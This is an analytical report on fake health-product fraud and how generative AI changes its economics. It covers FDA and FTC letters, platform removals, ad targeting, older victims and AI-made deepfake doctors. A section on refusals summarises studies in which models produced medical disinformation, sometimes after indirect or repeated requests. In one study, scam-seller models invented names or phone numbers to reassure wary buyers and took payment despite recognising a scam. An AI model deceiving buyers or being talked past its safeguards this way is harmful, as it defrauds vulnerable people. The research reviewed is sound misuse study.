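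Sarker, Lakamana and colleagues (2023), in *The Early Detection of Fraudulent COVID-19 Products From Twitter Chatter*, tested whether tweets could have revealed fraudulent products before the FDA wrote to their sellers. They collected about 578 million COVID-19 tweets from 19 February to 31 December 2020. They took 221 product and seller names from 183 FDA letters, then removed repeats, names from after 2020 and names with fewer than ten mentions. This left 44 phrases, including "chlorine dioxide" and "colloidal silver". Software then added common misspellings.

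For each phrase, the team compared daily mentions per 1,000 tweets with a 14-day moving average. They recorded an alarm when mentions rose more than three standard deviations above that average, far beyond the phrase's usual daily variation. For 34 of the 44 phrases (77%), the first alarm came before the first FDA letter. For six it came within a week after the letter, for three it came more than a week after, and one phrase never triggered an alarm. Sarker and colleagues noticed that an FDA warning usually prompts discussion of a product, so the six alarms that came in the week after a letter may well be reactions to it.

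The 77% probably overstates how useful the alarm would have been at the time. Sarker and colleagues began with products the FDA had already identified, so they did not test whether the method could pick these out from other phrases that suddenly became popular. They did not count false alarms, which they thought acceptable because experts would review every signal. Several phrases were also very broad, such as "essential oil" and "traditional Chinese medicine".

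The scoring also favours products with late letters, because any alarm before the letter counted as a success. The FDA's letter about elderberry syrup came 265 days after the data began. If mentions had varied at random along a bell curve, a phrase would have had about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm in that time. Real tweets come in bursts, which makes false alarms more likely. An alarm may also come from tweets warning about a product rather than selling it. In a sample of 200 tweets about chlorine dioxide, 37% contained misinformation or marketing, and 32.5% contained information or news.

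Other evidence supports the finding that the letters were late. Mackey and colleagues found the last fake-cure tweets in their study on 4 April 2020, and by then the FDA had sent only 16 letters. Tran, Sheikhan and colleagues (2021), in *Unsubstantiated health claims for COVID-19 infections are led by cannabidiol*, counted 130 FDA letters about unapproved COVID-19 products up to August 2021. The agency sent 12 in March 2020, 28 in April, 26 in May, and no more than 11 in any later month.

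Slow detection was probably not the main reason. By 17 November 2020 the FDA had identified more than 1,200 fraudulent or unproven products but sent only a little over 132 letters, according to FDAnews' *FDA Blasts Fake COVID-19 Treatments in Warning Letters*. Some letters covered several products, and the agency dealt with others through complaints to websites, but it clearly knew of far more products than it wrote letters about. Chlorine dioxide, for example, was already known. Unless the FDA could also act faster, earlier detection would mostly have added to its backlog.

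### Did sellers drop their claims?

FDA's *Fraudulent Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Products* lists 228 warning letters from March 2020 to January 2023, including letters about test kits, masks and thermal cameras. The FDA marks 157 of them (69%) as corrected, meaning that the firm no longer sells the listed product for COVID-19. These include 115 of the 142 letters from 2020, but only 42 of the 86 later ones. The firm may still sell the product for something else, and the FDA does not vouch for the firm's other claims.

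The FTC reports higher compliance. Its staff wrote that the "vast majority" of companies that received its letters corrected their claims, and an FTC official put the rate above 95%, according to Natural Products Insider, a trade publication. The FTC says every company in one later batch of 30 letters stopped making the claims. These are the agency's judgements of its own work, and they cover only claims about COVID-19.

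An outside check was less encouraging. Shover and Humphreys (2020), in *Debunking Cannabidiol as a Treatment for COVID-19*, looked at the websites and social media of sellers of cannabidiol (CBD), a cannabis extract, on 30 April 2020. Eight had received letters about COVID-19 claims, and six of these had removed the claims or added a prominent disclaimer. Four of the eight still made other medical claims like those in the FDA's earlier CBD letters. Another 18 companies had received ordinary letters, with 15 days to reply, about claims for diseases such as cancer. Nine of them still marketed CBD as a treatment without a disclaimer.

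Shover and Humphreys conclude that the stricter letters worked better. Their result of six out of eight comes from too small a sample to be sure, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction more than one time in five. They also had no comparison group of sellers who received no letter, and some sellers may have dropped their COVID-19 claims anyway.

Neuro XPF, which the FDA now marks as corrected, was still urging customers to "energize your immune system" with CBD. Three companies that had received ordinary letters in 2019 had since added content presenting CBD as protection against COVID-19 or as good for immunity. Whole Leaf Organics was still advertising "cancer fighting" capsules in April 2020, after receiving an ordinary letter in November 2019. The FTC later sued its owner over COVID-19 claims for a supplement.

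A seller loses little by deleting the word "coronavirus", because the same bottle can still be sold for immunity or anxiety. Giving up the product costs more, and sellers seem less willing to do it. *An Observational Study of Regulatory Violations Related to Online Tobacco Product Marketing* tracked retailers after FDA letters told them to stop selling particular tobacco products. Of 47 retailers with working websites, 20 still listed a named product 3 to 18 months later, and the researchers could not tell whether another 14 did.

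Letters also reach only sellers the FDA can identify. Of the 130 letters that Tran and colleagues studied, 114 went to companies in the United States. Many of the sellers that Mackey and colleagues found gave only a WhatsApp number or asked for a direct message. High compliance among named American companies therefore shows little about anonymous sellers or sellers abroad, whom the agencies would find harder to sue.

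### What happened when Facebook removed vaccine posts

The best-designed test of removals concerns vaccine misinformation. Broniatowski and colleagues followed 216 public Facebook pages and 100 public groups that mainly discussed vaccines. In total, 206 were antivaccine and 110 were provaccine. The team used data from the year up to 15 November 2020 to project what would have happened without Facebook's new rules, then compared the projection with the actual figures up to 28 February 2022. Including provaccine pages and groups helped the team account for events that affected both sides, such as the arrival of the vaccines.

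Facebook removed 37 of the antivaccine pages and 28 of the antivaccine groups. Posts fell 51% below the projection on antivaccine pages and 68% below it in antivaccine groups, but engagement (likes, shares, comments and other reactions) did not clearly fall. In the groups it was 33% above the projection, so the average remaining post drew about four times as much engagement as expected. On the pages it was 27% below, but the margin of error ran from 72% below to 90% above, so a large drop there is still possible.

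The comparison has other weaknesses. There were only eight provaccine groups, and when the team compared the antivaccine groups with them, the rise in engagement was no longer statistically significant. The study also left out private groups, and five of the antivaccine groups went private.

Some of the audience seems to have moved to smaller platforms. Links to BitChute, Rumble and Gab became about three times as common. The odds that a post on an antivaccine page promoted alternative medicine were 32% higher than projected, so removing false vaccine claims did not stop the promotion of unproven remedies.

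*Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in more than 400 million tweets. The most prominent American vaccine sceptics produced a smaller share of tweets after the new rules, but under "five strikes" their tweets got 40% more retweets per follower than projected. Across all sceptical communities, the share of vaccine tweets rose from about 25% before the rules to about 60% by the end of 2022. Arguments over the vaccine rollout could explain part of the increase, and the team does not claim that the rules caused it.

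These results probably apply best to sellers who build a following. Followers want the content and may look for a seller's next account, as antivaccine readers apparently did. Paid adverts are different because most viewers never asked to see them and are unlikely to search for one that disappears. A platform can also check who is paying before an advert runs, which it cannot do with ordinary posts.

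Sellers also need to make a profit, unlike people who post out of conviction. If a platform removes the invented campaign after ten days, the seller loses $1,700 of the $3,000 he paid to start it, and he loses the same amount on each new campaign removed as quickly. Removals might therefore discourage sellers more than they did antivaccine campaigners, but only while new campaigns are expensive. If the fixed cost fell to $500, each ten-day campaign would make $800, and the platform would have to remove it within four days for the seller to lose money.

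## Which costs does generative AI lower, and which does it leave alone?

Cheaper production would make removals less effective, but production is only part of a seller's costs. In the invented campaign, the seller spends $10,700: $5,000 on advertising, $1,500 on refunds and payment fees, $1,200 on goods and delivery, and $3,000 on the fixed cost F. Generative AI can make most of what the $3,000 buys, but the other 72% of the spending goes to things it can't make, such as ad views, capsules and postage.

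### What an advert costs to make

In August 2026 Google charged software developers about 10 cents per second for AI-made video at 720p, which is sharp enough for a phone screen. Its rates for that and for other parts of a campaign work out roughly as follows:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| 30-second video | $3 |
| One image | 3 to 7 cents |
| One minute of speech read from a script | 3 cents |
| One minute of speech translated into another language | 4 cents |
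| 17,000 words of text | 17 cents |

The price of AI video has fallen quickly. The Decoder's *Google Veo 3 adds 1080p 9:16 video and drops prices by half* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Google cut its standard price for video with sound from 75 to 40 cents a second, and the price of a faster model from 40 to 15 cents. At the old standard price, a 30-second advert cost $22.50. Some clips will be unusable, but a seller who kept one in ten would pay about $30 for a 30-second advert at the 2026 price.

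Reliable figures for the human-made equivalent are harder to find. Amazon Ads says a traditional streaming television advert costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes months of work. But Amazon sells an AI alternative, so it has a reason to choose an expensive comparison. A seller of turmeric capsules never needed a television advert, only a cheap actor and a freelance editor, and the invented $3,000 is meant to cover that kind of job.

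The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Can Generative AI Create Low-Cost Personalized Video Ads That Engage Consumers?* (2025) describes work by Madhav Kumar and Anuj Kapoor with an Indian online retailer. They estimate that a company pays a one-time fee of about $120,000 for a celebrity endorser to record template videos and for a digital avatar of the celebrity. Software can then use the avatar to make 10,000 personalised videos for less than $10,000. Including the one-time fee, each video costs about $13, compared with about $120 for a conventional one, a saving of roughly 90%. Kumar and Kapoor call these back-of-the-envelope figures.

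About $12 of that $13 pays for the endorser and the avatar. A seller who takes a real doctor's face and voice from a conference recording pays no endorser, so each video costs less than $1. On these numbers, an honest advertiser saves about 90% and an impostor saves more than 99%.

Text has been cheap to produce for longer. In *Health Disinformation Use Case Highlighting the Urgent Need for Artificial Intelligence Vigilance*, Menz, Modi and colleagues (2024) asked one public language model for false articles about vaccines and vaping. In 65 minutes they generated 102 articles, totalling more than 17,000 words, aimed at groups such as young parents, older people and people with chronic illnesses. The articles included invented testimonials from patients and clinicians, and scientific-looking references. Other tools made 20 realistic images in under two minutes, and using AI avatar technology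 took no more than five minutes, according to Medical Xpress (2023). The researchers were health professionals with no special knowledge of how to get round a model's safeguards.

That is one article every 38 seconds, though the average article was only about 170 words. The exercise measured output, not whether readers would believe the articles or buy anything because of them.

Accounts are cheap too. When Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz tested Meta's advertising checks in November 2025, he paid $30 or less to set up each account. With $30 for video, $30 for an account and a few dollars for text, images and a web page, a simple campaign could plausibly have a fixed cost of $100. That excludes the seller's own time, which is probably now the larger part of the cost.

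### The same campaign with a $100 fixed cost

If F falls from $3,000 to $100 and nothing else changes, the invented campaign goes from a loss to a profit:

| Fixed cost | Days before removal | Advertising cost per view | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 10 | 1 cent | loses $1,700 |
| $100 | 10 | 1 cent | earns $1,200 |
| $100 | 5 | 1 cent | earns $550 |
| $100 | 10 | 1.3 cents | loses $300 |
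| $0 | 10 | 1.3 cents | loses $200 |

All these figures are invented, so the amounts mean little. What carries over to real campaigns is how the terms work against each other.

Removing a campaign deters the seller much less when the campaign is cheap to produce. The expensive campaign needed 24 days to recover its fixed cost, and the cheap one needs about 18 hours. If a platform halved the cheap campaign's life, the seller's profit would fall by more than half, but he would still have a reason to start again. To make him lose money, the platform would have to remove the campaign on the first day.

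Small audiences also become profitable. Each view earns 0.26 cents after advertising costs, so a seller with a $3,000 fixed cost needs about 1.15 million views to break even, while one with a $100 fixed cost needs about 38,500. That could make it profitable to target people with a rare disease or speakers of a less common language. The saving matters much less for a very large campaign. With five million views, the seller would earn $10,000 with the higher fixed cost and $12,900 with the lower one, so he would run the campaign either way.

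In the last two rows, advertising costs 30% more. Each view then costs 1.3 cents and brings in 1.26 cents, so the seller loses money on every view, even if the advert is free to make.

### Fifty adverts instead of two

Cheap production can also raise the conversion rate q, because a seller can try many adverts and keep the best.

Suppose that most adverts for a product sell to 3 viewers in 10,000, as in the base example, but one in twenty is strong and sells to 6 in 10,000. Nobody can tell in advance which adverts will be strong. A seller who makes two adverts has about a 10% chance of getting at least one strong one, and a seller who makes fifty has a 92% chance. Over 500,000 views, an ordinary advert earns $1,300 before fixed cost and a strong one earns $7,600. If the seller could spot a strong advert at once, his best advert would earn about $1,900 on average if he made two and about $7,100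 if he made fifty.

Fifty adverts at $3,000 each would have cost $150,000, so no small seller would have tried. At Google's price, fifty 20-second clips cost $100.

But the seller can find the strong advert only by buying views. Sales are too rare to be a good guide. After 10,000 views, an ordinary advert would have sold about three bottles and a strong one about six, so the ordinary one could easily sell more by chance. Giving each of fifty adverts 10,000 views would also use up the whole campaign. He can judge sooner from clicks. If one viewer in 200 clicks on an ordinary advert and twice as many click on a strong one, 2,000 views would bring about 10 clicks or about 20, which is enough to discard most of the ordinary adverts. Testing all fifty this way uses 100,000 views, a fifth of the campaign. If clicks always identified the strong advert, the seller would still earn about $6,000 on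 average before fixed cost.

The test costs $1,000 in advertising, compared with $100 for the videos. Advertising has replaced production as the cost that limits the testing of new pitches.

The gain also depends on how much the adverts differ. Fifty near-copies of one script are about as likely to contain a strong pitch as a single advert is. An advert that attracts clicks also may not lead to sales.

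Advertising platforms have begun to offer this kind of testing as a service. Horwitz's test adverts asked viewers whether they wanted to make 10% a week on their money. Meta's software suggested ten alternatives, with AI-made people of different ethnicities and new wording, such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" It recommended that he approve all ten so that Meta's system could test them and spend his money on those that performed best. He declined, partly because Reuters's rules barred him from publishing some of the claims in the new text. His own adverts still reached more than 20,000 people in a week.

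Horwitz's test shows that a seller no longer needs to know how to make or compare variants, at least on Meta's platforms. Shops have usually left that work to affiliates. Because Horwitz turned the alternatives down, his test can't show whether they would have brought in more people.

Horwitz planned to spend about $300. If he spent it all, he paid at most 1.5 cents for each person he reached, which suggests that the invented price of 1 cent a view is about right.

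### Answering the customers

His adverts also brought in more than three dozen inquiries, and he replied that he was a reporter. Someone selling a fake cure would have to persuade those people to pay. Sellers who took orders by direct message or WhatsApp in 2020 had to do this for every sale.

The base formula leaves out the work of answering messages because its buyers order through a website. Suppose instead that ten people write in for every one who buys, and that a worker paid $6 an hour spends five minutes on each. That adds $5 to the cost of each sale, or $750 over the campaign, which is more than half of the $1,300 the campaign earns before fixed costs.

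Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied romance-baiting scams, which depend far more on conversation. Workers befriend people online for weeks and then steer them into fake investments. Criminal groups run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia with trafficked labour. The team interviewed 145 insiders and found that 87% of staff in one division of about 300 people in Myanmar did scripted chat, either making first contact or building trust, though other compounds may differ. From late 2024 the team also asked about AI. All 34 insiders interviewed in that period reported using ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies.

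Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers chat for seven days with a model and a human operator, and the volunteers believed that both were people. Both partners followed agendas based on scam playbooks. The volunteers reported significantly more trust in the model. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers (46%) did so for the model and four (18%) for the human.

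The comparison is weaker than it looks from those percentages. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced scammers. They recommended a puzzle app while the model recommended a productivity app, and some volunteers may have preferred the productivity app. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. Still, a small supplement seller is more likely to hire someone with six hours of training than an expert manipulator, so the experiment may fit that seller better than it fits the scam compounds.

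No insider described a scam run entirely without people. Senior staff always handled the final stage, when the victim hands over large sums. Selling a $60 bottle of capsules has no such stage. Insiders also said that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model, but that was in 2024 and 2025 and may no longer be true.

*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) gives more recent costs. Squire, who works at the security company F-Secure, instructed ten commercially hosted models to act as a seller who offers free patio furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance, a common scam in which the furniture never arrives. The instructions didn't use the word "scam" or try to bypass safeguards. The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 simulated conversations (61%), usually by the third exchange. Running both sides of the conversations cost $18.12, or about 2.5 cents per payment. With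 four of the models, the seller's side alone cost less than half a cent per payment.

The buyers were models too, and Squire warns against assuming that real people would behave the same way. Each model played both buyer and seller, so a gullible buyer could make a seller look skilled. The instructions also mentioned a simulation, which may have made the models more cooperative. The cost figures are more robust, because even if real customers needed a hundred times as much conversation for each payment, the cheapest models would still cost less than 50 cents a sale, compared with $5 for the hypothetical worker.

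In Squire's results, the most suspicious buyers wanted proof that the seller was a real person they could find again, and only 21% of them paid in the conversations where the model played along. Several models convinced such buyers by making up a name or a telephone number. A chatbot could do the same when a customer asks whether a pharmacist stands behind a product.

### Do refusals make fraud more expensive?

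AI companies train their models to refuse some harmful requests, and a refusal delays the seller. The length of the delay depends on how easily he can find a model that complies.

The evidence that refusals work comes mainly from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) put series of questions about romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of company bosses to fourteen models. Of the answers, 88.5% were refusals or too generic to use, and only 5.6% contained material that a criminal could use straight away. Requests that hid their purpose got more help than open ones, but seldom much. The two models with their safeguards removed were more useful, and 22.5% of their answers were ready to use or better.

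Those results may be better evidence about criminal expertise than about adverts. Mai and colleagues asked for help at every stage of a crime, from choosing victims to avoiding detection, and judged the answers partly on whether they went beyond what a web search would give. A seller of fake cures mostly needs persuasive copy. Mai and colleagues also tested only text, made little effort to get round the safeguards, and used models that are now at least about a year old.

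In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion*, Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) instructed five models to answer health questions falsely, in a scientific tone. They did this through the interfaces that companies offer to software developers. Of 100 answers, 88 were disinformation, including claims that certain diets cure cancer and that garlic can replace antibiotics. Four of the models gave false answers every time, and the fifth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did so 40% of the time.

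In November 2025 much the same team tested the public versions of six chatbots with 90 requests each. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Claude produced no disinformation, while the other four produced it in 238 of 360 attempts. One of the four refused every direct request but complied with nearly all the indirect ones, so a test using only direct requests would have given it a perfect score.

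Safeguards can also get worse. Microsoft's Copilot refused every direct request in a similar test in 2023 but complied with 14 of 30 in 2025. It ran on a model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, so the difference between Copilot and ChatGPT probably lies in how each company sets up its service. Caution in one area also doesn't carry over to another. Grok complied with 19 of the 30 direct requests for health disinformation, yet a later version was the only model to refuse all 120 of Squire's scam conversations.

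Repeated attempts can also get past a model's refusals. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, the most resistant model refused 15 of 50 requests for medical disinformation over four rounds of attempts and complied with the other 35.

Squire also found that some models kept playing the seller but agreed to take payment only on delivery. This kept the buyer's money safe, a protection that a count of refusals would miss. In 133 conversations, however, the seller model wrote that the exchange might be a scam and took the money anyway.

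A seller needs only one model that complies, and each of these tests found at least one. This was already true in 2023. PracticeUpdate's *Health Disinformation Use Case Highlighting the Urgent Need for AI Vigilance* reports that Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat did not help to produce disinformation in volume that year, but OpenAI's developer tool did. In the $100 campaign, refusals would have to add $1,200 to the fixed cost to wipe out the profit. Spending an hour or two looking for another model would cost far less, and the seller has to do it only once. Refusals probably keep out some casual sellers who try one of the stricter chatbots and give up.

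This judgement applies only to text, because none of these studies tested whether video and voice tools refuse to imitate a real doctor. Refusals may matter most there, since a convincing copy of a particular person is harder to make by other means. The deepfake doctors already online show that some people get past whatever obstacles exist, but not how much it costs them.

### What stays expensive

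Generative AI doesn't make capsules or postage cheaper, and banks still bill sellers for chargebacks. A chatbot might reduce refunds by soothing some unhappy customers, but none of these experiments tested that. Advertising is the largest remaining cost, and cheaper production could even increase it.

Meta and other platforms sell advertising space by auction, so the price rises if more sellers can afford to make adverts and bid for the same viewers. With F at $100, the invented campaign stops making money once a view costs 1.24 cents, a rise of 24%. The platform then receives the money that the seller saved on production. Viewers may also tire of the adverts. The same campaign only breaks even if the conversion rate falls by 19%, from 3 buyers in 10,000 to about 2.4.

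Some evidence suggests that advertising prices are rising. Business Monthly's *AI Advertising* (2026) cites a marketing firm's estimate that the average cost of a click on a Google advert rose by 12.9% in 2025 and by nearly 40% over three years, while conversion rates improved by 7.5%. If the invented campaign's costs and sales had changed by those three-year figures, it would lose about $230 before paying to make any adverts. But the firm sells marketing systems, and its figures don't show that AI caused the increase.

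Fraudulent sellers probably can't change the price much by themselves, because they bid against every honest company that wants the same viewers. Those companies can now make adverts more cheaply too, and their extra bids could make advertising unprofitable for a seller whose margin is a quarter of a cent per view. Viewer fatigue may be the weaker of the two effects, because people tire of a particular advert, and a seller who can make fifty can replace it.

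A platform can also deliberately raise the price of advertising for suspected fraudsters. Horwitz reports that in 2024 Meta began charging them more to win its auctions when it was not certain enough to ban them. Meta told Reuters that in the months afterwards its tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. A 26% surcharge would eliminate the hypothetical campaign's margin, however little the advert cost to make.

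None of this applies to sellers who post videos from ordinary accounts and pay nothing for views. If such a video got 50,000 views at the base conversion rate, it would bring 15 sales and $630 after goods, delivery, refunds and fees. The seller would lose $2,370 with a $3,000 fixed cost and make $530 with a $100 fixed cost. The cost of production was nearly his only barrier, and it has mostly gone. But he still needs the 50,000 views, and the free sales posts of 2020 mostly drew little response.

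## Whom do the adverts reach, and do AI fakes sell better?

A seller who can make fifty adverts for $100 still has to show them to people who will buy. On the large platforms, software does most of the targeting, so the seller does not need to know who his customers are or tell the platform that he wants to reach old or sick people.

### How an advertising system finds buyers

An advertiser on a platform such as Facebook chooses a goal, which may be views, clicks or sales. If he wants sales, his website sends the platform a record of each purchase. The software shows the advert to a broad group at first and compares the people who clicked or bought with those who scrolled past. Buyers may watch videos about joint pain, for example, or have bought supplements before. From these patterns the software estimates how likely each user is to respond. The platform auctions its advertising space and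 considers this estimate along with each advertiser's bid, so a turmeric advert can win a place in front of someone with arthritis even if a car maker bids more.

The invented campaign sells to an average of 3 viewers in 10,000. Suppose that a tenth of the audience has painful joints and that 12 in 10,000 of them buy, compared with 2 in 10,000 of everyone else. If the software sends half of the 500,000 views to people with painful joints, sales rise from 150 to 350, and the campaign earns $9,700 before fixed cost instead of $1,300. The $8,400 gain is almost three times what the seller saves by making the advert with AI.

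The same software serves honest advertisers, and it counts a purchase in the same way whether or not the advert's claim is true. According to internal Meta documents obtained by Reuters, users who click on scam adverts are likely to see more of them because the system delivers adverts according to users' interests. Meta's spokesman said the documents gave a selective view of how the company handles fraud, according to the articles reprinted by The Pulitzer Prizes. The documents concern scams in general and, as Reuters describes them, don't quantify the increase. The effect could be especially strong for fake cures if Troesken is right that people who stay ill go on to try other remedies, because the system can use a click on an advert for one useless arthritis capsule to choose whom to show the next.

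American regulators have begun to treat this as the platforms' problem. In September 2026 the FTC (2026) asked the public whether its rule against impersonating businesses and government should cover the platforms' role. In its notice, the FTC blames platforms that profit from optimising adverts "regardless of whether the third parties are legitimate" (quoted in MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads*, 2026).

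Sellers can reach particular patients without paying for views, because a post's subject partly determines who reads it. Media Matters, an American media watchdog, found made-up personal stories, most with AI-made images, that sold supplements to women with fertility problems or polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal disorder. A woman with neither condition would probably scroll past. Meta's documents also mention people who promote fake cures in cancer-treatment groups, where patients have already gathered. Cheap production lets a seller afford a separate story for each disease.

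### Who sees the adverts

In July 2026 the New York Times published an investigation of hundreds of AI-made doctors, healers and wellness influencers who promoted supplements to Americans on social media. Many were invented experts. Others imitated real doctors without their permission, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). In one of the videos quoted in Kaur's *Your Wife Won't Recognise You*, a woman shows how she looks on the first day of taking beetroot and again on Day 50.

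The adverts "appear to be targeting older women", according to the newspaper's summary, reproduced in beSpacific's *The Fake Influencers Selling Wellness on Your Feed*. EMARKETER's *AI doctor fakes and phony wellness influencers fuel health scam ads* reports that they also target people with existing health conditions, and that some falsely claim a supplement works better than prescription drugs. One buyer of a supplement called Rosabella Moringa was an older woman with an autoimmune condition.

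An advert's content shows whom the seller had in mind, but the platform's software may have delivered it to a different audience. Outsiders cannot check this for most American product adverts. Meta's public Ad Library gives spending, views and viewers' ages for American adverts about politics and social issues, but not for those selling products such as capsules.

The best delivery figures therefore come from a related fraud. Medicare is the American public health insurance scheme, mainly for people over 65, and many adverts on Facebook promise its members grocery cards or cash allowances that do not exist. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, examined more than 90,000 adverts in the Ad Library and picked out the 30 Medicare scam advertisers who had spent the most, who ran 42,984 of them. Knutsson, a consumer technology columnist, gives its main findings:

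| Measure | CCDH's figure |
|---|---|
| Views, 12 March 2025 to 11 March 2026 | 215 million |
| Meta's estimated revenue in that year | $12.4 million |
| Meta's estimated revenue including earlier years | $14.3 million |
| Share of views by people over 65 | 73% |

The adverts drew 215 million views that year, nearly six times the total for all earlier years on record. If the 73% share applies to that year, people over 65 accounted for about 157 million of those views, or roughly two and a half for every American of that age. A separate estimate of 185 million views by over-65s probably includes the earlier years.

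The 73% is weak evidence about the audience for a fake dementia pill, because these advertisers were selling benefits and insurance plans, not cures, and an offer about Medicare would attract older people under any delivery system. But like sellers of fake cures, they used deepfakes of public figures, including Donald Trump and Oprah Winfrey, and reached their audience through the same auction. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* describes the same pattern among 63 scam advertisers who spent $49 million on more than 150,000 political adverts on Meta's platforms, often aimed at older people with offers of fake government payments.

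CCDH's totals put Meta's revenue at $12.4 million for 215 million views, or 5.8 cents a view, nearly six times the 1 cent in the invented campaign. All About Cookies' *Meta Made $14.3 Million From Facebook Medicare Scam Ads* describes a removed advert that cost about the same, at 4 to 7.5 cents for each person reached. Horwitz paid 1.5 cents or less, but his adverts also ran in India and Brazil, where advertising is usually cheaper.

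At 5.8 cents a view, the capsule seller would lose money even on viewers with painful joints, who bring in only 5 cents. Medicare schemes can pay more because brokers earn a commission each time someone switches plans. These schemes may push up the price by bidding against one another, so a capsule seller might pay less to reach the same people. But the most sought-after older viewers still seem expensive to reach, which favours sellers who charge high prices, trap buyers in subscriptions or get views for free.

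Meta took roughly 21 hours to remove an advert in which a fake Trump offered a grocery card, and by then it had reached between 200,000 and 250,000 people. Advertisers in CCDH's study had an average of 151 adverts removed each and kept placing new ones. Meta replied that it had removed more than 159 million scam adverts in a year, 92% of them before anyone reported them.

There is much less evidence about other groups. *An Amish avatar and an AI monk are pitching supplements* (The Star, 2026) reports that Rosabella's AI-made promoters also appeared in Spanish, as naturopaths and nutritionists with different faces but the same voice. Translated speech costs about 4 cents a minute, so a seller has little reason to advertise only in English. Nobody has published figures on how many Spanish speakers saw those posts or bought the product. Meta's documents show that shoppers in Taiwan also bought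 bogus supplements through its platforms.

People without health insurance have an obvious reason to try a $60 capsule before seeing a doctor, but the closest official case is about insurance, not cures. In April 2026 the FTC accused Innovative Partners of posing as the government and large insurers to sell inadequate plans to people looking for cover.

### Who loses money

Official loss figures seem to confirm that older people are the main victims. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing more than $3 billion to fraud in 2025, five times as much as in 2020 (Rijo, 2026, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*). The FBI, which counts internet crime separately, recorded $7.7 billion in losses for the same age group and $4.6 billion for people in their thirties and forties (AARP, *New FBI Report*).

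These totals contain very little health fraud. Three categories made up two-thirds of the FBI's figure for older people: investment fraud at $3.52 billion, fake technical support at $1.04 billion and romance scams at $584 million, according to HousingWire. The FTC's numbers also depend on a few very large losses. About 123,000 older people reported losing money in 2025, and they lost an average of more than $24,000 each, as much as 400 people would spend if each bought a $60 bottle. In an earlier report, the FTC (2025) attributed most of the rise in older people's losses to losses of over $100,000.

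The age gap is smaller in the number of fraud reports than in dollars lost. Only about 46% of fraud reports in 2025 included an age, and people over 60 filed about a third of those. They make up roughly three in ten American adults, so they report fraud about as often as everyone else. They lose more partly because they have more money. Novak (2026) notes in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* that Americans aged 62 to 80 hold about half of the nation's wealth.

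Unreported fraud adds to the uncertainty, and the FTC's estimates of older people's true fraud losses for 2025 range from about $13 billion to $119.5 billion, depending on the method. Fake cures are probably among the least reported frauds, because a $60 loss is seldom worth reporting and buyers who feel better don't know they were cheated.

A lawsuit gives more direct evidence of who pays, though it covers only one brand. 404 Media reports on the case, which is against the network behind Rosabella's AI-made influencers, and describes the buyers sought by the network's promoters, who earn commissions on sales, as largely elderly. Given the posts about fertility, younger women may be a bigger part of the market than the official data suggest, and the FBI's and FTC's totals would not show it.

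### Can viewers tell a fake doctor from a real one?

People already struggle to tell AI voices from real ones. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners heard recordings of real speakers and AI copies of them. They thought the copy and the original were the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified an AI voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

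In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), listeners judged 58% of cloned voices to be human, compared with 62% of real voices and 41% of generic AI voices, which did not copy a particular person. An impostor who clones a real doctor's voice therefore has an advantage over a seller who uses a generic voice for an invented expert, though newer models may have narrowed the gap.

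Both experiments asked people to listen for fakes. Someone scrolling through videos on a phone has not been warned, hears the voice once and is thinking about her sore knees, so she may be less likely to notice a fake. But a video also gives her clues that a recording does not, such as lips that do not match the words. Neither experiment tested a complete deepfake video of a doctor.

Detecting a fake matters less if people cannot judge the advice it gives. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 300 people read answers to medical questions. Some answers came from doctors on an online health service and others from a language model, whose answers physicians had graded for accuracy. Participants could not reliably tell the two sources apart. They rated the accurate AI answers above the doctors' and the inaccurate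 ones about the same as the doctors'. Many also said they were likely to follow the inaccurate advice. Participants had no money at stake, but they also faced no sales pressure.

People also trust adverts because of where they appear. All About Cookies reports that a 79-year-old woman in Las Vegas who nearly fell for a Medicare scam asked her granddaughter why it would be on Facebook if it was a scam.

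AI-invented experts are entering a market where many people giving health advice already lacked qualifications. According to Harvard Health's *Many older adults get health information from self-defined experts online*, half of American adults under 50 and 35% of older ones in a 2026 survey got health information from social media influencers or podcasters, only a minority of whom are health professionals. Many of these adults may doubt much of what they hear, but a seller who needs 3 buyers in 10,000 viewers doesn't need most viewers to trust the advert.

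Human influencers are not very candid either. Nutritional Outlook, a trade magazine, describes a study of German influencers who promoted supplements on Instagram. None gave the dose as a share of the recommended daily amount, warned about overdoses or mentioned interactions with medicines. Just over half of the product names suggested exaggerated or false effects. An AI-made adviser that leaves out the same information will therefore not seem much worse to viewers.

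### Do AI pitches persuade better than human ones?

On average, AI fakes probably don't sell much better than those written by people. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared messages from models with messages from people. The models' messages were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The studies covered different subjects and older models, so the average may hide cases where AI does better or worse.

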